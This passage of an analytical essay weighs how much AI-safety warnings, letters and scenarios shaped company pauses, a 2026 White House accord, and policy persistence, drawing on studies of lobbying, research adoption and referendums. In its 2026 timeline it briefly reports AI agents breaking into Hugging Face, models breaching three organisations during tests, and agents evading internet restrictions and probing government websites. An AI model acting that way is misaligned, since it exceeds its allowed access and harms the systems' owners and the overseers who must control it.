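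The reader is right about the starting point, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a politician who had never heard of the scenario would probably have given much the same reply about China. Vance's willingness to consider a pause is only weak evidence that the scenario influenced him, because Douthat had raised the subject and "I don't know" is an easy answer to a hard question. The clearest sign of the scenario's influence may be the question itself. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo, and a columnist who had not might never have asked a vice president about pausing AI.

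A claim that the scenario changed American policy also has to pass a hoop test, which is that the administration should have taken some step toward slowing down or preparing to. In July 2025 it published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. One could argue that the plan would have been even more aggressive without the scenario, but unless a draft shows the change, this is the kind of adjustment that TASO warns against.

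No one has traced a public decision by Vance or the administration to *AI 2027*. The critic's opposite claim, that the scenario encouraged a race, also has little support, since racing was official policy both before and after the scenario was published. *AI 2027* did make its authors better known, and it probably helped Kokotajlo get his Senate hearing in September 2026. This gave them more access to policymakers, but Congress has not yet adopted what Kokotajlo asked for.

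### The pauses and the accord of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and governments took several steps similar to those that people worried about AI had long wanted. The order of events makes it harder to argue, as a supporter might, that these steps resulted from influence that began with a letter from AI workers and eventually reached the White House.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's new safety policy drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate |
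| 9 July | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2040* |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Late July | Employees of AI companies sign the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
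| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has halted some tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China; by then OpenAI has begun another pause |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a safety accord |
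| 3 December | Officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable models, dates from September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Neither the letter nor the summer's incidents can have caused these laws, because both laws came first. The laws are better evidence that advocacy groups can influence legislation. Encode AI and two other groups sponsored SB 53, and in California a bill's sponsors often help to write it and find votes for it. Their sponsorship is documented, but it doesn't show how many catastrophes the law will prevent.

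The letter and the incidents both came before the companies' pauses, so both pass the test of timing. The activities the companies stopped are more informative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments.

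If fear of another breach drove these decisions, the companies would be expected to stop the kind of work that had led to breaches and resume once they had better controls, which is roughly what they did. The letter's signatories had asked for American support for international work on pacing tools, so a company persuaded by them would more probably have lobbied for those tools or limited its research on automation. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites, but in both accounts the pause came after something agents had done.

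Anthropic's history also suggests that incidents moved the company where arguments alone had failed. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had weakened its commitment to pause. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Years of argument from people inside and outside the company had not preserved the pledge. Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. The comparison is imperfect, since pausing certain training for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the pledge might have required.

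The incidents may not have been sufficient by themselves, though. OpenAI had a written threshold for "Critical" cyber capabilities, and in early August the company said it could not rule out that its next model had reached that threshold. It also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. AI safety researchers had been urging companies to adopt such thresholds since 2023. A company without them might have responded to a breach with only a software patch and an apology. On this account, the pause required both the incidents and the researchers' earlier work. The rival account is that customers, lawyers and the threat of a Senate investigation would have forced a pause anyway. OpenAI's internal messages from July might show which account is right, if they record who proposed the pause and why.

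Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their reports on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its pause. The published reports therefore cannot have caused the pause, although private conversations with the investigators might have contributed.

### From the letter to the White House

It is more plausible that the letter influenced Amodei's essay. The letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and about seven weeks later Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then agreed in nearly the same words. Someone might start with a 0.3 probability that the letter had shaped how Amodei presented his argument. If the chance of a matching title is 0.5 if the letter did shape it and 0.05 if it did not, the match raises that probability to about 0.81.

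This is evidence that he adopted a phrase. The essay proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without slowing down, and Altman promised to match that commitment. So the letter's language spread further than its main request. The incidents are also a good alternative explanation for why both companies suddenly wanted to show that outsiders were watching them.

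The White House accord came 17 days after the essay. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The essay may well have influenced these commitments, since the external audits resemble Amodei's evaluators and Anthropic and OpenAI were among the signatories. But auditing is also a standard remedy when the public loses trust in an industry, so a company could agree to it to rebuild trust without accepting any argument about superintelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology.

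The later details show clearer signs of the incidents' influence. In December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quoted the White House as saying that one purpose of the internal controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face. Reuters' article of the same title has the same statement, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. This wording would be less likely if the main concern had been the automation of AI research, the subject of the July letter.

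The accord does not limit how fast companies may improve their models. Trump had said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The claim that the warnings persuaded him to slow AI down therefore fails a hoop test. The warnings may still have helped persuade him to accept some outside checks, but the incidents and the companies' need for public trust are strong rival explanations.

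By early December the companies had adopted the accord on paper. According to CNA, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, to have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027, and to "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. None of these deadlines had passed, so there was no effect to measure yet. Open Magazine had reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. If a company misses a deadline, how the government responds will be better evidence of its intentions than the September ceremony.

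The dialogue with China is closer to what *AI 2040* recommends. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents. The announcement came 11 weeks after the scenario and two months after a letter calling for international work. But the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and presidents often announce new dialogues at summits. The incident channel again fits the events of the summer. A smoking gun for the scenario's influence would be something specific to Plan A, such as a joint project on inspecting data centres, but the announcement included nothing like that.

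### Influence in an unwanted direction

An effort can make a large difference and still lead to results that the people who started it oppose. Szilard urged the US government to consider the atomic bomb because he wanted the United States to have it before Germany. By 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was publicly opposing the bomb's use on Japan and warning of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but he did not control what the government did with it.

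Warnings about AI may have had a similar result. Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of the two decades before 2023 warning that artificial general intelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

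Altman's remark is not fully reliable, because he had a motive to tease a critic and did not witness DeepMind's fundraising. But other evidence supports the part about DeepMind. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel around the Singularity Summit of 2010, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. The conference gave the founders access to an investor who already took their goal seriously when few others did.

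The written record is stronger for OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its main early donors, publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman praised the same book and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. OpenAI's founders announced it that December.

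A sceptic can answer that founders like to give noble reasons for profitable plans, so a public statement about safety would be likely even if safety had played no part. The email is stronger evidence because Altman did not write it for the public. He may have chosen his argument to suit the recipient, a potential donor who feared AI, but even then the email shows that this fear helped to raise the money. The warnings contributed to the founding, along with Musk's wealth, recent advances in machine learning, and researchers willing to leave Google.

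People who worried about AI also funded these companies to make them safer. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had long paid for research on AI risk, led the first large investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had started largely out of concern about safety. These donors accepted the argument for having a careful company at the front of the field, rather than misreading the warnings as a politician might.

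The evidence that the warnings influenced the companies' founding and funding is stronger than any evidence connecting *AI 2027* or the July letter to a government's decision. It includes private correspondence, money and a founder's testimony. The effect on the speed of AI is much less certain. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so a second set of conditions sufficient for rapid progress may already have existed. OpenAI probably brought the commercial race forward when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but we can only guess by how long. The companies also employ many of the people who work on making AI safe, and some of that work might not have happened at Google. Someone who thinks the race would have started a year later without the warnings has to weigh that year against the safety research,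 and the founders' emails provide no evidence for that comparison.

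## Whether people judge their influence too high or too low

People study cases such as the nuclear scientists and *AI 2027* because they are striking, so these cases can't show whether people usually judge their own influence correctly. Answering that question requires studying a whole group of attempts to influence events, including the forgotten ones.

### What a good test would need

Before each effort, the people making it would have to write down how likely they thought the outcome was with and without it. Someone else would then record what happened in every case and compare the results with similar cases in which nobody tried.

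Suppose an institute believes that its briefings raise the chance that a legislator will support an AI bill from 30% to 40%. It could test this by choosing at random which legislators to brief, then comparing the two groups. If it briefed 50 and left out 50, luck could easily produce a 10-point gap or hide a real one. It would need about 350 in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. An institute could run this test on American state legislators, since there are more than 7,000 of them, but not on the handful of companies that build the most capable AI.

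Published forecasts in AI policy often don't estimate the forecasters' own influence. *AI 2040*, for example, gives the odds that Plan A will be adopted for any reason, not how much the document itself would change those odds. The studies in the table come from other settings, so they are only indirect evidence about groups that work on AI.

| Setting | Forecasts made without knowing the result | Outcomes | Comparison with cases where nobody tried |
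|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries and prize boxes | Yes, by the participants themselves | Exact odds known | Yes |
| Lobbying in Washington | No | 98 randomly chosen issues | No |
| Trials in American cities | Yes, mostly by outsiders | All 73 trials | No |
| A talk to Brazilian mayors | No | Over 1,800 municipalities | Yes |
| Futures studies | No | Selected examples | No |

### Illusions of control

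In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion of control as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that people would feel too confident in a game of chance if it resembled a game of skill, for example if it let them make a choice. In her best-known experiment, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while people who had received one at random wanted $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of her experiments, in which some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. When Langer then offered everyone a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds, 64% of the first group kept their old ticket, compared with 32% of the second.

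The effect of choice has not replicated well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 new versions of the ticket experiment with 10,825 people and found no sign that choosing gives people an illusion of control. In the last version, one of three boxes contained a dollar, and participants knew that each box was equally likely to contain it. Of those who had chosen a box, 19% gave unequal odds, compared with 36% of those who had been assigned one.

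In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated this version with 3,064 people, and the figures were 22.0% and 22.2%. People who held superstitious beliefs, such as in horoscopes or unlucky numbers, were more likely to give unequal odds, whether or not they had chosen their box. Langer's participants may therefore have had another reason for keeping their tickets, such as fear of regretting the sale.

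Another of Langer's findings has held up better in replications. She and Jane Roth reported that people who win often at the start of a game of pure chance come to think they are good at predicting it. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered online study, succeeded, but with a smaller effect than expected. The other attempt had mixed results. If the effect extends to politics, an institute whose first report happens to reach a minister may attribute this to skill and expect too much of its second.

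But these experiments could only have found overestimation, because the participants had no influence over the result. A group that advises an AI company has some influence, so it could judge that influence too high or too low.

### What lobbying changes

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, objected that people usually study lobbying through captivating examples. They drew a random sample of organisations from lobbying records, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

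Policy had not changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, or on six in ten after four. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that if interest groups are supposed to produce change, they are "a surprisingly ineffectual lot".

The publisher's summary, on Chicago Reference, turns this into the claim that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. That is misleading, because the most common aim among the 214 sides the researchers found across the 98 issues was to protect the existing policy. Lobbyists with that aim succeeded when policy stayed the same for four years.

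Most groups worried about AI want new laws, so they face the harder task. Policy changed at all on 40% of the issues, so someone who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing within four years should have a reason for expecting much better odds. Even 40% is a generous benchmark, since it includes changes that the bill's supporters might have hated. Money and other resources were only weakly related to success, partly because strong campaigns bring out strong opponents. Allies in government mattered more, and about 40% of the leading advocates were themselves government officials.

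Baumgartner and colleagues did not measure counterfactual influence, though. When two strong sides block each other, either might win if the other stopped campaigning. A group that helps defeat a federal ban on state AI laws may conclude that it achieved nothing, because no new law was passed. So campaigners can underestimate their influence even when most campaigns for change fail.

Four years may also be too short to measure success. On about two-thirds of the issues, the people interviewed had already been active for at least two years. A review by the Progressive Policy Institute noted that the chance of change grew with time and suggested that the success rate might have passed 50% in a longer study. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by the same researchers, returns to the same issues. But people who expect the main decisions about AI within a few years cannot wait two decades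 for a victory, so the four-year figure is more useful to them.

### Good evidence that cities did not use

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) compared experts' forecasts with what governments did. Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioral Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters, emails and other messages. A typical trial tested whether a simpler letter would persuade more people to pay an overdue fine. In 2021 the researchers began asking each city department whether it had used any of the new versions after the trial.

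Cities had done so in 20 of 73 cases, or 27%. On average, 118 forecasters had predicted 32%, which is not significantly different. Most of the forecasters were academic researchers. The 19 on teams like the one that ran the trials, who came closest to judging their own kind of work, predicted 37%. This hints at overconfidence, but the group is very small.

The forecasters were much less accurate about what would make a city adopt a change. They expected strong evidence to matter a great deal, and predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, according to a policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024). Cities adopted 30% of these, and 25% of the changes that had shown no benefit. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and colleagues wrote that experts "over-estimate the extent of evidence-based adoption". This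 means that experts overestimated how much adoption would depend on the evidence, not that they greatly overestimated how much cities would adopt overall.

The trials were too few to show that evidence made no difference. When the researchers ranked them by effect size, adoption rose from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, which could be luck or a real but modest response to the evidence. The forecasters had expected a rise from 13% to 49%.

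The best predictor was whether the city already sent a similar message before the trial. If it did, it adopted the new version 67% of the time (14 of 21). If the trial introduced a new message, the city adopted it 12% of the time (6 of 52) and otherwise usually sent nothing. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. The researchers mainly attribute the gap to organisational inertia, since an office that routinely sends a letter can easily change the wording.

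The officials had not forgotten the results, either, as 14 of the 15 who mentioned their trial's results had them right. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful of seven possible changes. If the cities had adopted every effective version, the trials would have improved their target outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, compared with the actual gain of about 0.89.

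Most AI proposals start with fewer advantages. These cities had agreed to the trials, helped design the messages, and cleared the legal and political obstacles in advance. An AI institute that sends a ministry an unrequested report should probably expect much less than 27%. It may do better by proposing an extra test to a company that already tests its models than by proposing a new inspectorate, even if the evidence for the inspectorate is stronger. The comparison is weaker in a crisis. The wording of a letter is rarely urgent for a mayor, but a break-in by a company's own AI agents can make safety its leaders' priority within days.

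### A talk that changed policy

Research can affect policy more than a pessimist might expect. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found this in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute talk. The presenter described trials showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and gave each mayor a short printed summary.

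The researchers invited mayors to a short talk, and 37.9% of them came. A survey of municipal officials 15 to 24 months later found that attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in the group without invitations. About 334 mayors attended, so the talk led roughly 33 extra municipalities to send reminders, an effect that few think tanks could match with a single talk.

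In a separate experiment, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. On average, they were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results of a real trial, and they moved their estimates toward those results. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but the researchers found no general tendency to dismiss unwelcome results.

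The experiments show that researchers would sometimes be wrong to believe they have no influence. They don't show that anyone underestimates their influence, because they did not ask researchers to predict it. The talk also had unusual advantages. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, and the invitation came from an association that the mayors trusted. Some mayors may have responded to hearing about the idea, or to the recommendation, rather than to the evidence. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, the talk seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent some kind of message, much as in the American cities.

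The result applies best to requests that one person can easily grant. A chief executive could let outside evaluators see a model before its release, much as a mayor could order a reminder letter. No single person can grant a treaty, and a group that asks for one will face well-informed opponents, whereas no one argued to the mayors against reminder letters.

### Support that people overlook

People may also give up too early because they underestimate how many others agree with them. In a 2022 study by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but the average American guessed that only 37% to 43% did. If AI researchers or voters also underestimate support for safety rules, some will stay silent because they think they are alone.

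Politicians also misjudge public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American state politicians and found that members of both parties, especially Republicans, overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. A campaigner who corrects this mistake may have more influence than expected. But the same mistake would make conservative causes look more popular than they are, so it does not lead all campaigners to underestimate their chances.

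Support is also much easier to find than influence. A poll may show that most voters want stricter rules for AI without showing that the issue would change their vote.

### Rare large successes

Even if most efforts fail, the average effort may be worthwhile. Holden Karnofsky made this argument for philanthropy in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Suppose 100 campaigns cost $1 million each. If 99 achieve nothing and one achieves something worth $500 million, the average return is $5 million per campaign.

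A short track record can mislead people in both directions. If each campaign has a 1% chance of success, an organisation that runs ten has about a 90% chance of seeing none succeed, and may then decide that it has no influence. An organisation that sees one of its ten succeed may think each campaign has a 10% chance.

Baumgartner and colleagues found some support for the idea that policy changes in large steps. After four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Their sample also included large successes in proportion to how often they occur, unlike a collection of famous cases. But 98 issues are too few to be likely to include a success that happens once in a thousand attempts.

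For the same reason, the argument is hard to check. If the chance of success in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the average return would be $0.5 million, half of what a campaign costs. A funder who saw 100 campaigns fail in a row would have learned little about which figure was right, because the chance of that happening is 37% if the true figure is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%. Anyone who justifies repeated failure by the size of a possible success therefore needs separate evidence that the success is possible, such as a plausible account of who would act and why.

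### How futures studies judges itself

Futures studies has tried to influence governments for much longer than AI governance has, and its own members have reviewed those efforts harshly. Rejeski and Olson argued in *Has Futurism Failed?* (2006) that Americans paid less attention to the long term than they had in the 1970s. In their account, the movement peaked in 1980, when the government published *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, which sold 1.5 million copies. Ronald Reagan's administration had little interest in it. Congress's research service lost its futures group in the early 1980s, and in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the effects of new technologies.

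Their evidence is mostly about attention. An expert they cite estimated that writers were publishing about half as much on the future as in the mid-1970s, but that decline doesn't show that the earlier work had changed any decisions. They also pointed out that dozens of other countries had begun studying their futures since the Cold War. The sales of *Global 2000* are more useful to AI groups, because a report can have a huge audience and still lose its influence when a new president takes office.

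Riedy reviewed the field a few years later in *The influence of futures work on public policy and sustainability* and called its influence "disappointing" on the whole. The reasons he collected include shallow work, recommendations without clear actions, and reluctance to engage in politics.

He drew on two evaluations of the British government's Foresight Programme. In 2003, Miles and Keenan credited the programme with spreading foresight methods through ministries and agencies, but criticised its second round for having no clear connection to "policy timetables and levers". In 2006, Cameron and colleagues found that the programme had come under pressure when its conclusions raised difficult issues for public policy. Both evaluations are about twenty years old, and the success they describe is limited, since a ministry can adopt a method without making better decisions.

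Riedy found that futures work had most influence when decision-makers sponsored it, but that such work seldom challenged their basic assumptions. More critical work came from outside government and had less visible effect. AI groups face the same choice between influence and criticism. An AI company may accept most of an internal team's recommendations because the team has stopped making ones the company would reject. If the team measures its influence by counting accepted recommendations, it will overestimate that influence.

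The futurists may be too gloomy about their influence, because many of them hoped to change the course of civilisation, and most achievements look disappointing by that standard. Riedy also relied mainly on published material, which leaves out advice that worked in private.

### Self-reports and remembered successes

Riedy's list of successes is less reliable than his list of failures. He gives futurists much of the credit for public concern about the environment and cites Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which imagined a future without birdsong. Carson was a marine biologist, and few people would call her book futures studies if it had failed. A field that counts famous books like this one but leaves out similar books that were forgotten will look more successful than it was.

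Another of his examples is the Great Transition Initiative, which promotes a shift to a sustainable society. He relied on a personal message from Paul Raskin, its leading author, for evidence of its influence on policy, education and networks. Raskin may have been right, but people who run a project have reasons to remember its successes. Rejeski and Olson similarly praise the oil company Shell, whose scenarios led it to take a possible disruption of Middle Eastern oil seriously before the embargo of 1973. They do not say how many companies wrote scenarios that did not help.

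People can also overestimate their influence without forgetting anything. Suppose the presenter in Brazil had asked only the mayors who attended whether they now sent reminder letters. If those mayors were otherwise like the mayors who weren't invited, about 42% would have said yes. The presenter might have claimed credit for all of those mayors, although the talk accounted for only about a quarter of them.

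Other records make influence look smaller than it was. One American city stopped sending the text messages it had tested for court hearings, but later sent similar ones about citations. DellaVigna and colleagues counted this separately from ordinary adoption, and a less careful survey would have missed it. An official may likewise use an idea from an AI report years later without remembering where it came from.

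To check the officials' memories, DellaVigna and colleagues asked each department that still sent the message for its current version and compared it with the versions in the trial. An AI institute could similarly compare a company's safety policy with what the institute had asked for, if it had kept a list of all its requests, including those the company didn't act on.

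## Whether an early effect lasts

A company that adopts an institute's request this year can drop it next year, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A theory of change for the long-term future must therefore also show that an effort's effect will last through later events for as long as the outcome depends on it.

### A constant yearly chance of loss

The simplest model assumes that each year has the same chance, r, of bringing an event that cancels the difference. On average, the share of the effect that remains after t years is then

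(1 − r)^t.

If r is 1%, 37% remains after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. If r is 0.1%, the figures are 90% and 37%.

An effect can end in two ways. Suppose a campaign wins a testing rule for AI models. A later government might repeal the rule, or the government might have adopted it a few years later without the campaign. If the yearly chance of repeal is 1% and the yearly chance of adoption without the campaign is 4%, then r is 5%, and only 36% of the campaign's effect remains after 20 years. The rule still has an 87% chance of being in force then, so a campaigner who checks only whether it has survived will overestimate the remaining effect.

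Planners rarely know r, and this uncertainty can change the answer a lot. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After a thousand years, the expected share is the average of 0.004% and 90%, or about 45%. Using the average rate of about 0.5% would instead give 0.6%. Over very long periods, nearly all the expected effect comes from the possibility that it is unusually durable.

### Tarsney's model

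In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a model of this kind to test whether improving the far future is still the best use of money when effects fade. One reason for doubt is that perhaps nothing people do now would make a lasting difference. Another, which he finds more plausible, is that perhaps some actions would, but nobody can tell which. For example, someone who knew the chances of every consequence could write a book of exact instructions for the people in charge, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

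Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. The expected value of the risk work after that date is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in that chance, v(t) is the value of civilisation per year at time t, and e^(−rt) is the continuous version of (1 − r)^t. Two kinds of event cancel the effect here. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place.

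Tarsney chose most of his numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. He credits the $1 million with a share of that increase proportional to the labour it buys, which makes p two in 100 trillion.

The value of civilisation depends on whether people settle other star systems. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so while they are still settling our galaxy, dividing r by ten multiplies the total value by about 10,000. If they stay on Earth at today's level of value, the same change multiplies the total by at most ten. The table gives the value of the risk work as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

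| Yearly rate r | Humanity settles the stars | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |

The risk work does more good if r is below about 1 in 7,400 with space settlement, or 1 in 83 million without it. The second threshold is extremely hard to meet, but it depends on p. If p were one in 10 billion and the solar system eventually produced 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the risk work would do more good as long as r was below about 0.6% a year.

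Tarsney does not claim to know r, so he estimates the lowest probability a reasonable person could give to the favourable cases. He thinks there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars if it survives the next thousand years, and at least a further 1 in 1,000 chance that r will then be one in a million or lower. These two assumptions alone make the risk work worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. Adding small chances of faster travel, and of huge populations of digital minds running on the energy of whole stars, raises the figure to about 160 billion.

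Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection for someone who simply maximises expected value. But nearly all of the 47-fold advantage comes from a one-in-a-million case, and even then the donation has only a two in 100 trillion chance of making the difference, so the combined chance is about 2 in 100 quintillion. Many people doubt that we should base decisions on such tiny chances, and Tarsney shares some of that unease. A donor who puts p nearer one in 10 million, and thinks a stable, spacefaring civilisation more likely than not, does not have to rely on chances nearly as small.

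### Objections to the model

One objection is that r may not be constant. Many longtermists think the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall, which would strengthen their case. Tarsney kept r constant partly because future technology may bring new risks, just as most of today's main risks were unimaginable a century ago. An anonymous reviewer objected to the digital-minds scenario and suggested that its probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this overconfident, and the 47-fold figure does not depend on that scenario.

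A more serious objection is that civilisation might last while its quality swings between good and bad, in which case ensuring its survival would have an expected value near zero. Tarsney replies that the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be an odd coincidence. However, his argument from small chances gives more weight to good futures than to bad ones, because he assumes in a footnote that, outside the best scenario for digital minds, each settled star has an expected value of at least zero. A critic could use the same reasoning to cancel the largest gains, by claiming at least a one-in-a-million chance of equally vast populations of suffering minds. The method also requires precise probabilities, which people who are clueless in Greaves's sense do not have.

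Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, because people can undo a reform or might have achieved it later anyway. This matters when choosing what AI policy should aim for, because most efforts to govern AI are reforms of this kind. Economists have some evidence about how long reforms last.

### Policies that barely passed

To study whether policies persist, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared proposals that narrowly passed in referendums with ones that narrowly failed. Comparing all policies that passed with all that failed would reveal little, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. But a proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote probably has about as much support as one that gets 49.5%, and something as trivial as the weather may have decided which one passed. If the first is much more likely to be in force decades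 later, this is probably because it passed. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

His sample, described in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), covers more than 800 policies in American states since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

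The gap narrowed quickly at first, because many of the losing proposals passed within a few years or decades, and much more slowly after that. If 40% of a difference remained after 100 years, r in the constant-rate model, which assumes a steady decline, would be about 0.9% a year, and 16% would remain after 200 years. Because the decline actually slows, Freitas-Groff expects well over 16% to remain by then, though there are no data covering that long a period.

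He found little sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place. His data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention to a question after the vote, so the result tends to stay, whichever way the vote went. Policies with a large effect on public budgets lasted about as long as others. Persistence was weaker for policies that received more news coverage or directly affected more people. Where politicians could bargain over the amount, as with taxes, a failed proposal often passed later in a weaker form.

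These results suggest that some evaluators have been too pessimistic about policy work. Effective altruist charities had often assumed that a victory brought a policy forward by about five years, whereas Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force. But mistakes also matter more, because a badly drafted AI law could last just as long as a good one, and a campaign that loses narrowly cannot count on winning next time.

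### Why AI rules may not last as long

Public attention to AI probably won't fade the way attention to an old referendum does. Each new model or accident gives companies and campaigners a reason to reopen the debate, so AI rules may be less durable than the average policy Freitas-Groff studied.

A rule can also stay in force while achieving less and less, as American export controls on computers did in the 1990s. Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy was operative, which for most subjects that states vote on is a reasonable proxy for whether it still has an effect. But a law that defines dangerous AI by the computing power used to train it may lose its effect within a few years while remaining operative.

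Many AI measures are also easier to cancel than a state law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, attributes the success or failure of such orders to the power of interest groups. A sympathetic president can help a weak group by acting alone, which may gradually soften the opposition. On this account, an AI order would last longer if it quickly created organisations that wanted to keep it, such as a profitable auditing industry. The White House accord of 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary. State AI laws have firmer legal status, but Congress could override many of them with a single act.

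Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums, so the pattern is not limited to American states. But all his evidence comes from a period when human voters and officials ran governments. Superintelligence might abolish the institutions that keep old policies in place, or make those policies last far longer than any referendum result has.

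### AI as a cause of lock-in

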